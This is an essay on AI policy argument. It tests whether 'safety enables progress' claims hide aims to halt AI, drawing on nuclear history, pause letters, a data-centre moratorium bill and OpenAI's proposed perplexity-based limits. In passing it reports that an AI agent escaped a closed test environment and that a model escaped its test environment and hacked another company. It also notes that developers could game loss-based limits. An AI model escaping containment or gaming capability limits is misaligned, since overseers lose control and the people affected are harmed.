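The accident did hurt projects already under way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* cites a finding that reactors under construction at the time had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The institute blames new safety requirements imposed on half-finished plants. Both sides can use this figure, since the rules followed an accident but may also have been an overreaction to it. Chandler (2020), in *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*, reported that MIT researchers who studied fifty years of construction data found that changing safety rules were only one of many causes of rising costs. Builders also lost a lot of time redesigning plants at the last minute to suit local conditions.

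Regulators had been tightening the rules since about 1970. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared review times before and after a 1971 court ruling that made the nuclear regulator carry out its own environmental assessments. Permits to build a reactor took an average of 14 months if the regulator issued them before the ruling, and 33 months if the utility applied after it. Oversight had been increasing for most of a decade when the accident happened, which is awkward for Tegmark's view that proper oversight would have spared the industry. But Benson also found that reactors with longer reviews before they began operating later had fewer minor safety incidents, about 0.4% fewer for every 1% of extra review time. He warns that his data can't show that the reviews caused the improvement.

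The international evidence that nuclear accidents slowed reactor construction is stronger for Chernobyl than for Three Mile Island. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. The effect of Chernobyl wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. However, Just Security cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and Csereklyei acknowledges an earlier study that found large effects from both accidents. The result for Three Mile Island therefore depends on the method. Worldwide construction starts had been falling since 1977, before either accident.

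Csereklyei expects an accident to do lasting damage in the country where it happens, so Three Mile Island could have mattered in the United States but not much elsewhere. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go further and conclude that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. They say the United States aimed to have 1,000 plants by 2000 and was on the path to energy independence, but this is hard to reconcile with the collapse in orders before the accident.

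*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives some support to Ng's explanation. It describes a coal-industry lobby that campaigned against government support for nuclear power in the 1960s, and an oil executive who gave $200,000 to the anti-nuclear group Friends of the Earth in 1970. It also compares the donations that members of Congress received from fossil-fuel companies with their votes on nuclear bills. Members who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially when the vote was close, but not before. The lobbying Ng complains about seems to have begun to sway Congress only after an accident had frightened the public, as one would expect if the backlash claim is right.

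The same economists show that the number of working reactors in the United States stopped growing just after Chernobyl. But growth was going to stop at about that time anyway, because reactors take years to build and American utilities had placed their last order eight years before the accident. The timing therefore doesn't prove that there was a backlash.

It is also hard to say how much of the fear was exaggerated, because the safety record depends on the precautions. The AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* quotes Sofia Guerra, a supporter of nuclear energy, as saying that it is safe "because we make it safe".

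Accidents made nuclear power's problems worse, but the industry was already in serious trouble, at least in America. Germany is perhaps the best case for the backlash claim. Its government had reversed an earlier decision to phase out nuclear power, but after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 it ordered every plant to close. Even in Germany, the accident revived a policy that already had strong support.

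AI companies have far more eager customers and investors than American nuclear firms had in 1979, so an accident like Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, might not slow them much. A disaster on Chernobyl's scale could plausibly set the technology back by a decade or more in some countries, which is a good reason to spend money on preventing one. But precautions can slow an industry too, as licensing delays slowed nuclear power in the 1970s, so an advocate of any rule has to show that it would prevent more delay than it causes.

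### Better products

The usual example for the product claim is training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Kelly told Allen that her head of safety, whom Allen identified as Paul Christiano, was one of the technique's inventors, and she called the technique a key driver of both AI development and AI safety.

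Human feedback helped turn systems that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. This is perhaps the best example of safety research paying off commercially. The technique is limited as a safety measure because it rewards whatever answers raters like, and those may be wrong.

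Other safety work gives customers nothing they would notice. A company that spends months checking whether its model could help terrorists make a virus may greatly benefit the world, but the checks won't make the model better at everyday tasks like writing emails. And some safety advocates would only partly welcome a technique that makes AI more useful, because it attracts more investment into systems they already think are advancing too fast.

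The product claim is also a weak argument for legislation, because companies already have a reason to adopt techniques that improve their products. Programmers complain that AI tools waste their time with code that is almost right, and a company that solved this problem would sell the solution without a law requiring it. Allen put a similar objection to Kelly, asking why the government should get involved if safer AI sells better. She replied that the stakes were very high, that the government knew more about threats to national security, and that laboratories were following different standards. These are sensible reasons, but they concern harms to the public and coordination problems, which the market may not fix.

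### Safety as a part of progress

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues that safety is part of progress. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, a June 2023 essay for Roots of Progress, he points out that early cars had no seat belts and that many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. Engineers made these technologies safer by learning from disasters, which worked, but only after people had died. Over the twentieth century, societies came to expect more testing before a product went on sale. Crawford considers this an achievement, like the growth of wealth, and thinks AI should benefit from it too.

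He knows that people can take safety too far. In his view, excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments, and opponents of new technology have always used safety arguments to fight it. When engineers proposed passenger railways in the 1820s, one British critic hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

One strongly pro-progress reader replied on the Roots of Progress site, "I don't know who these people are who want no safety at all". The reader said that critics of AI regulation object to too much safety, safety measures that come too early, and the wrong kind of measure, such as the rules European officials were then drafting. The reader added that if developers had to stop until someone could guarantee that AI would do what people want, they would never start again.

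Crawford largely agreed. He said that regulating AI too heavily or pausing its development would be bad, and he used nuclear power to explain which kinds of safety he favoured. He praised containment buildings as good engineering that helped prevent casualties at Three Mile Island, but criticised the approval system for giving regulators no incentive to weigh costs against benefits.

This exchange suggests that many accelerationists could accept "safety enables progress" without changing their position on any bill. If progress includes safety by definition, as Crawford holds, then a safer world is a more advanced one, other things being equal. But other things are rarely equal, and a legislator can't use the definition to decide how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk.

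Crawford also has a political argument, which he calls secondary. People are already worried about AI, he says, and if nobody offers them a plan that lets development continue, governments will adopt some other plan. This is a version of the backlash claim in which the backlash can happen without a disaster.

### Survival

Nobody denies that people must survive to benefit from growth. An economy of machines might keep growing without them, but few people would call that progress. The dispute is over whether further development of frontier AI is likely to kill people or permanently take power from them, and whether a given restriction would make this less likely. The survival claim can therefore work like one of Shackel's Troll's Truisms, because its obvious truth lends credibility to a much more doubtful forecast.

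Malo Bourgon defended the forecast itself in his statement to senators. The evidence for it is mainly theoretical arguments, experiments on current models and expert estimates, such as those from researchers surveyed in 2024. There is no record of past cases to check these estimates against, as there is for reactor accidents.

### What each claim can justify

The trust, backlash and product claims all depend on development continuing. They can justify standards that companies must meet while building and selling AI, including one that delays a particular model until it passes a test, but a halt of unknown length needs a different argument.

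| Claim | Restrictions it can support | Could it support a halt of unknown length? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Testing, disclosure and privacy rules for AI products | No. A halt does not make existing products more trustworthy. |
| Backlash | Precautions against large accidents, incident reporting, emergency plans | Only if disaster is likely, the backlash would cost more progress than the halt, and milder measures would fail. |
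| Product | Research funding and shared technical standards | No. It depends on developers continuing to improve their products. |
| Survival | Anything from standards to a halt, depending on the size of the risk | Yes, if continuing is dangerous enough and a halt would reduce the danger. |

The backlash claim can justify a halt only under demanding conditions. A 5% chance of a disaster that leads to a twenty-year ban is an expected loss of one year of progress, which would not justify a five-year halt, let alone one with no end date. An advocate would have to argue that a disaster is very likely, or that the public reaction would end the technology permanently. The nuclear evidence doesn't support anything that strong, since the effect of Chernobyl faded in some regions.

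Even the survival claim does not necessarily imply a halt. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction might believe that mandatory testing would be enough to prevent it, or that a halt in one country would only let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

Suppose an advocate tells a senator that safety enables progress because people won't use AI they don't trust, and the senator agrees. A month later the advocate asks her to support a moratorium on frontier AI, arguing that a moratorium is a safety measure and she has already accepted that safety enables progress. When she asks how stopping development could help, the advocate says there will be no progress if everyone is dead. The advocate is equivocating, because the senator accepted the trust claim and the advocate is now relying on the survival claim, which she has never considered. The advocate may sincerely believe both,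 and could have avoided the fault by saying that the moratorium rests on a separate argument and then making it.

When asked about the pause letter, Kelly answered with the trust claim. She was defending tests and voluntary guidance, which that claim can support, so the motte-and-bailey charge does not apply to her.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Evidence that Americans happily use chatbots they distrust weakens the claim about trust, but doesn't address whether AI might cause a catastrophe. A critic who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible still has to answer the case for testing products before hospitals buy them.

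A senator who is unsure which claim an advocate is making can ask whether he would still want the restriction if AI posed no threat to human survival. Most supporters of incident reporting could say yes, but a supporter of an indefinite halt would usually have to say no, and the discussion could then turn to the risk of extinction.

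## What pause letters and extinction warnings commit signers to

Critics usually cite an advocate's signature on a letter or statement as evidence that the advocate wants to stop frontier AI. The strength of that evidence depends on the document's terms, and two of the best-known documents would not stop frontier AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter Tegmark raised with the senators, had 27,565 signatures by May of that year. That same month, leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its letter with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures.

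Three more documents date from 2026. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter to the US government. The copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI capabilities in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

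| Document | What would stop | For how long | What would end the halt | AI's benefits in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months. The fallback, a government moratorium, has no stated length. | No explicit condition. Labs and outside experts would write safety protocols during the pause. | A "flourishing future with AI" |
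| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres, and many exports of computing hardware | No fixed term | New laws on AI products, workers and data centres, with a clause that ends the moratorium | Economic gains, which workers should share |
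| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable | AI could help create "a dramatically better future" |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Progress past each agreed limit on capability | Until developers meet the condition | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments, national security |

### What would stop

The pause letter asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and work instead on making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. It also suggested that regulators could identify systems more powerful than GPT-4 by setting a threshold for the amount of computation in a training run. On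 these terms, "only the frontier" is a fair description of what the signers wanted to stop.

The line is harder to draw for superintelligence, which the 2025 statement describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition could cover only a system that meets this description, or it could cover all work towards one. Many leading companies openly aim for superintelligence, so the broader reading covers much of what they do, including work on general models that they also sell as everyday tools. One signer, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a call for superintelligence research to stop, which is close to the broader reading.

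The data-centre bill would stop construction of AI data centres, which it defines in two ways. A site qualifies if its owners use it for the "development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It also qualifies, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The first definition includes data centres that only run finished models, such as those behind a translation service or a program that reads medical scans. The second could include a large scientific computing centre.

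Builders would have to stop work on unfinished sites, and owners could not upgrade existing ones. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which is probably almost every country at present.

Yet the bill would not prevent a company from training a more powerful model in its existing data centres. A shortage of computing would eventually slow frontier training, but a company could keep its training runs going by rationing its customers' use. The bill would therefore restrict more than frontier training without halting it.

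OpenAI wants to define its limits by a model's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed this a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the one that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

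Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers could easily game it. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make their models much more capable without breaking the limit.

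"Pacing the Frontier" is an open letter whose signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that process. The letter sets no limit, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers call for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

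### How long a halt would last

The pause letter is best known for its six-month term, but it also contains two open-ended demands. The first is a government moratorium of unspecified length, proposed as a fallback. The second is that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which could take far longer than six months.

The authors' examples also suggest different kinds of halt. In a footnote, they listed technologies that society had already paused: human cloning, changes to DNA that children would inherit, experiments that make microbes more dangerous, and eugenics. Many countries still ban human cloning, and few people want to resume eugenics, so these are odd precedents for a short break. The institute gave a better precedent in the FAQ. In the 1970s, scientists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different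 organisms, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and then resumed their work. A suspicious reader could reasonably ask which kind of halt the authors had in mind.

The institute argued in its FAQ that other countries could not catch up during a pause because six months was too short. It also admitted that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its argument about other countries therefore holds only if the pause ends before that coordination is finished.

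The letter includes the words "at least" and a demand for a moratorium, so a signer who tells a senator that she only ever supported a six-month pause is leaving out part of what she signed. But this doesn't show that the six months were a pretence, because anyone who read the whole letter would have seen both.

In practice, signing the superintelligence statement meant asking for a ban of unknown length. The statement has no deadline, its conditions for lifting the ban are strict, and nobody is responsible for deciding when there is "broad scientific consensus" or enough public support. Consensus on safety looks far off, given how many of the researchers surveyed in 2024 saw a real chance of catastrophe.

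Mowshowitz signed the statement, but his own condition is slightly different. He wrote as thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying or losing control of the future is very low, though not necessarily zero. His condition concerns the danger itself, while the statement's conditions concern what scientists and the public think of it. His could be met while the public still feared a safe system, or remain unmet after the public had come to trust an unsafe one.

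The moratorium on data centres would last until Congress passed new laws, and most of what those laws must do has little to do with losing control of AI. The government would have to approve AI products before release, which is a safety condition, but it would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and local communities could veto them. Concern about extinction alone would give no reason to continue a halt over electricity bills, and people who mainly want economic growth would have good reason to fear that the conditions would never be met in full.

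The limits OpenAI proposes could be raised repeatedly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

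Downes is too harsh about the principle. A requirement to prove that safeguards work before going further is a conditional pause, which ends once developers meet a stated safety condition. It could tightly constrain developers if someone enforced it. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. But Downes is right about the text, which gives no first number, so a company could endorse it and change nothing.

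### What the signers say about benefits

Most pause letters and extinction warnings either call for a halt and praise progress in the same document, or do neither. If the motte-and-bailey charge were right, the call for a halt and the praise would appear in separate documents.

The pause letter ends with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of the systems they already have. In the FAQ, the institute went further and argued that pausing can itself build trust between scientists and society and "subsequently accelerate progress". Asilomar gives this some support, because biotechnology flourished afterwards. However, those scientists halted only particular experiments for a short time, so their experience is weak evidence about a moratorium with no end date.

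The superintelligence statement opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then turns to companies that are trying to build superintelligence "alongside tools". Because it names the two separately, the signers avoid the equivocation of praising "AI" and asking for a ban on "AI" while meaning different things by the word. It is a separate question whether tools alone can deliver unprecedented health, and someone who expects cures to come from superintelligence will think the ban gives up most of the benefits.

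The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made something like the survival claim when they wrote that "to realize AI's potential", society may need the option to buy time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduced, objected that this makes AI sound like "a grand good thing that just needs a little bit of extra care". He thinks AI's potential to wipe people out is much easier to realise. Mowshowitz found the objection too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

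Altman and Brockman based their position on the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They called this belief "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. In the same post, they said it was imperative to continue building smarter AI.

Sanders's bill would appeal least to AI enthusiasts. Its findings quote predictions of mass unemployment and surveillance, along with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. The bill assumes that AI will bring economic gains and focuses on who gets them. The extinction statement does not mention benefits, but it does not call for a halt either.

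Signing a sentence in praise of AI requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that the signer cares about progress. The scope of the proposed halt is better evidence, because the pause letter would have left existing products alone, as one would expect from authors who valued them.

### What a signature implies

A genuine signature is evidence that someone agreed with a text on a certain date. The Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added some false names to the pause letter before its official release. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers first saw it when the institute asked for their support. The institute also acknowledged that not all signers agreed with every part.

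The extinction statement commits its signers to very little. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they endorsed no particular policy. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble that the statement aimed to "open up discussion".

The list of signers confirms this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among them. All three were building frontier AI at the time and carried on. Some critics think company heads give such warnings as marketing. If so, their signatures are even weaker evidence that they want to stop.

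Organisers sometimes go further than the text people sign. The press release was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but signers could agree that both risks deserve priority without thinking them equally large. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used the same release to call for guardrails and new institutions, but he was speaking for himself, and signing the statement did not commit anyone to his proposals. The centre drew a similar distinction in its newsletter in 2025, describing its own statement as an acknowledgement of extinction risks and the superintelligence statement as a call for a moratorium.

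Politicians can also use a signature to support things the signer never agreed to. Sanders's bill cites the pause letter and the superintelligence statement as evidence that experts want "reasonable pauses". It quotes the letter only as far as the demand for a moratorium, three sentences before the authors deny wanting "a pause on AI development in general". The signers hoped that people would enjoy the benefits of existing AI systems, and a ban on new data centres could make those systems scarcer and more expensive. A signer may still support the bill, but a critic needs evidence of that beyond the signature.

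The bill treats conditional support the same way. It cites Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down if other countries did too. Neither statement is a request for the United States to halt alone.

Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" are asking for the ability to slow down later. Fortune (2026) described them as wanting tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The comments that Mowshowitz collected show that signers hold many different views. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

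Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and has since joined OpenAI, signed too. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. A critic could not tell from the signatures alone which of these three people wanted to slow down now.

Ball's signature is not a request for a slowdown, though his old argument about what a bill makes easier applies to the letter too. Someone who thinks that slowing AI would always be a mistake has good reason to oppose building the tools for doing so.

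An employee's signature also does not commit the employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but Meta's chief scientist signed it the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. The list later grew to 1,324 names, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signers made up only 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a count made at about the time of publication.

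Several signatures from one person can show more than any one of them alone. Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. He evidently wanted a halt to frontier training in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025. A critic therefore has good evidence for saying that he has asked for AI development to stop, as long as the critic specifies which development.

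### How far the texts bear out the charge

The charge holds only if some advocates want to stop frontier AI. Thousands of people who signed the pause letter did, at least as of 2023, and many more who signed the superintelligence statement want to stop the most ambitious work. But these documents are poor evidence that signers conceal their aims. The demand for a halt is the main point of both, and the organisers publicised it as widely as they could.

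Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are open about wanting a halt as well. They called their bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. That description understates the bill, which would also restrict the capacity to run AI that is already finished. An advocate who backed it while assuring legislators that she wanted to slow only frontier development would be misdescribing it, knowingly or not. So far the bill has had little prospect of becoming law. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, and the House version had nine co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

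The critics' best evidence is the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", which says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would take this phrase to mean present problems, such as the OpenAI model that had recently escaped its test environment and hacked another company, while signers would take it to include machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended the choice. He also thought that the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures, and that its reference to existing work on monitoring was a pitch to the White House.

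Neither of them works for the companies whose employees signed, so their account of the drafters' motives is partly guesswork. But both want strong action on AI risk and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. If they are right, the drafters chose a phrase that readers would understand in different ways, which comes close to equivocation. The ambiguity is about how bad the danger is, though, and the request to the government is the same on either reading. An official who agreed to it would be committing to develop tools for pacing AI, but could still refuse a later request to use them.

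OpenAI's proposal raises the opposite suspicion, that the talk of limits is for show and the company intends to keep building as fast as it can. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if nobody at his company could do anything about it. OpenAI's pause in September is evidence against this suspicion. The company could reduce the suspicion further by naming a first limit and letting outsiders check whether the limit is kept.

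## One speaker with two messages, or a divided movement

Elizabeth Kelly told a Washington think tank that safety drives innovation, while Malo Bourgon told senators that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. They hold different views, and neither is responsible for the other's statements, though a critic can make the AI safety movement look two-faced by quoting them side by side.

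Inconsistency, equivocation and insincerity are faults of a single speaker. An organisation counts as a single speaker when it issues official statements, sponsors a bill or has a director speak on its behalf, but usually not when an employee posts on X. A movement has no director and issues no official statements, so a critic who accuses a whole movement of these faults has to show that its members act together.

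### Where safety advocates disagree

The most restrictive policy is an indefinite halt, and its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Bourgon's institute. Landau-Taylor's hostile essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's plan as waiting, however long it takes, for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast, would accept a long delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but could put it off until 2040, when the world might be better prepared.

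Supporters of a conditional pause have yet to agree on the conditions. Some would halt development only if a stated danger sign appeared. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks matter and how to address them, but expects that their answers today would often conflict, with no clear majority. Two supporters of a conditional pause could expect it to last for very different periods.

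Others favour differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants faster work on cybersecurity and tools for checking information, and he distrusts any plan that concentrates power over AI. Someone with these views can easily make the enabling claim, because much of what they want is more technology.

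Many safety researchers work inside the AI companies and want to keep building AI, but carefully. Their employers' position can look hypocritical. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development but doubted that countries could reach an agreement. They are still racing, which is consistent with that preference if each believes that slowing down alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, though this belief is also convenient for anyone who runs an AI company.

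People from several of these camps sometimes sign the same text. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers of "Pacing the Frontier" and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Leo Gao, for one, did want to slow down.

### The case against pausing for people who fear catastrophe

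Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause in AI development. This contradicts an inference accelerationists often make, that anyone who expects AI to kill people must want to stop it. Leicht works on international AI policy and wrote the essay in 2026, shortly after Senator Sanders announced his moratorium on data centres. He doesn't think the world is heading for doom by default, but he accepts pause advocates' view of the risks for the sake of argument.

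Leicht begins with the favourable conditions that a pause would put at risk. Progress in AI currently depends on enormous data centres, which limit its speed and make it easy to see who is building frontier systems. Several private companies share the lead, so no government or single monopolist controls the technology. Democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht regards these conditions as good luck and doubts that an industry that stopped and regrouped later would be as easy to govern.

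Leicht's main argument is about which pause would become law. Safety advocates have allies who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of big technology companies, and those allies have larger constituencies. When the coalition has to compromise, the first details it drops are likely to be those that matter for preventing catastrophe. He expects "a pause, but perhaps not the export ban", or rules on releasing AI products but none on what companies develop internally.

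The most important detail, an enforceable international treaty, is also the hardest to get. Politicians who want an achievement before the presidential primaries would pass a domestic moratorium and promise to negotiate the treaty later. Computing power, capital and talent would then move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. A single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development, and it would have strong economic reasons to refuse.

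*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a way to test part of this. It models a leading AI developer and a follower, and estimates the probability of a global catastrophe under different policies. The baseline assumes that AI would take 18 months to pass through its period of fastest progress if nobody held it back. The final column gives the estimates for a 36-month period.

| Policy | Catastrophe, 18-month case | Catastrophe, 36-month case |
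|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Both pause for 24 months and comply | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| The leader pauses alone, works on safety and picks the best moment to start | 29% | 49% |

The model supports Leicht's view that a one-sided pause is much worse than a mutual one. But it contradicts his stronger claim that a one-sided pause would be a setback for safety, since the risk is still far lower than in a race. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that racing will probably end in disaster. It also depends on timing, because the follower overtakes the leader after about 12 months. A moratorium with no fixed term, like the one Sanders proposed, could easily outlast that.

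Leicht's own premises also suggest that the move abroad would be slow. If AI needs huge data centres and democracies control most of the supply chain, a rival could not rebuild the industry in a few months. Sanders's bill would restrict chip exports for this reason. Leicht replies that supply chains would eventually migrate and that computing power already abroad could be pooled. This reply is more convincing about a ten-year halt than a six-month one.

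His alternative starts with transparency rules, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would then support a market of independent auditors and use their findings to design narrow interventions. An advocate who followed this advice might fear extinction, oppose every proposed pause and tell senators that good oversight lets AI development continue. Jeffries and Chau inferred hidden aims from beliefs about extinction, so they would misjudge this advocate.

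### Allies with other reasons

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written about AI risk, raised a similar worry about allies in December 2022, when digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images. Some of his friends thought people worried about extinction should join the artists, since any restriction might slow AI development. Barnett disagreed, because AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and if one is restricted, the others can still advance. Such a restriction also changes what kind of AI companies build.

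His example was a strict copyright law that left companies with only very permissively licensed data, such as works in the public domain. Their models might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and safety researchers would lose data they needed. Such a law might slow AI down while making it harder to control, and Congress could find the law difficult to repeal.

Barnett also thought that such an alliance might be mildly dishonest. He was concerned about advocates who promote their allies' particular policies, such as copyright rules, only because those policies might slow AI. Such an advocate is being insincere if she tells legislators that she is defending artists' incomes. Barnett did not object to advocates who say that they agree with delaying AI but for a different reason.

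The artists would have campaigned for their rules anyway, so safety advocates who stayed away would have lost any chance to improve them. Barnett also allowed that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be desperate but sensible. Many advocates now think it is closer than that, so his argument may no longer give them much reason to hold back. This exception doesn't excuse the dishonesty, though, since an advocate in a hurry can still give her real reason.

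### Hope and fear in the same person

Surveys suggest that AI researchers often both praise AI and fear it. The charge would be most plausible if people rarely held both attitudes.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so worried optimists made up about a third of the sample. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

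AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round of the survey, run in 2024 and published in September 2026. Alexander points out that most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. A majority put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or more, and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority. Some of the respondents who put the risk that high must also have made this demand, which is much milder than a halt.

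AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey method, which has been similar in each round. The organisers invite authors from top venues and assign many of the questions at random, so each person answers only some of them. In 2023, 15% of the people they contacted responded. The organisers checked for signs that worried researchers were more likely to take part, but such a check can't rule out the problem entirely. Grace has argued publicly that stopping dangerous AI soon is very important, so readers have some reason to look closely at the wording of her questions.

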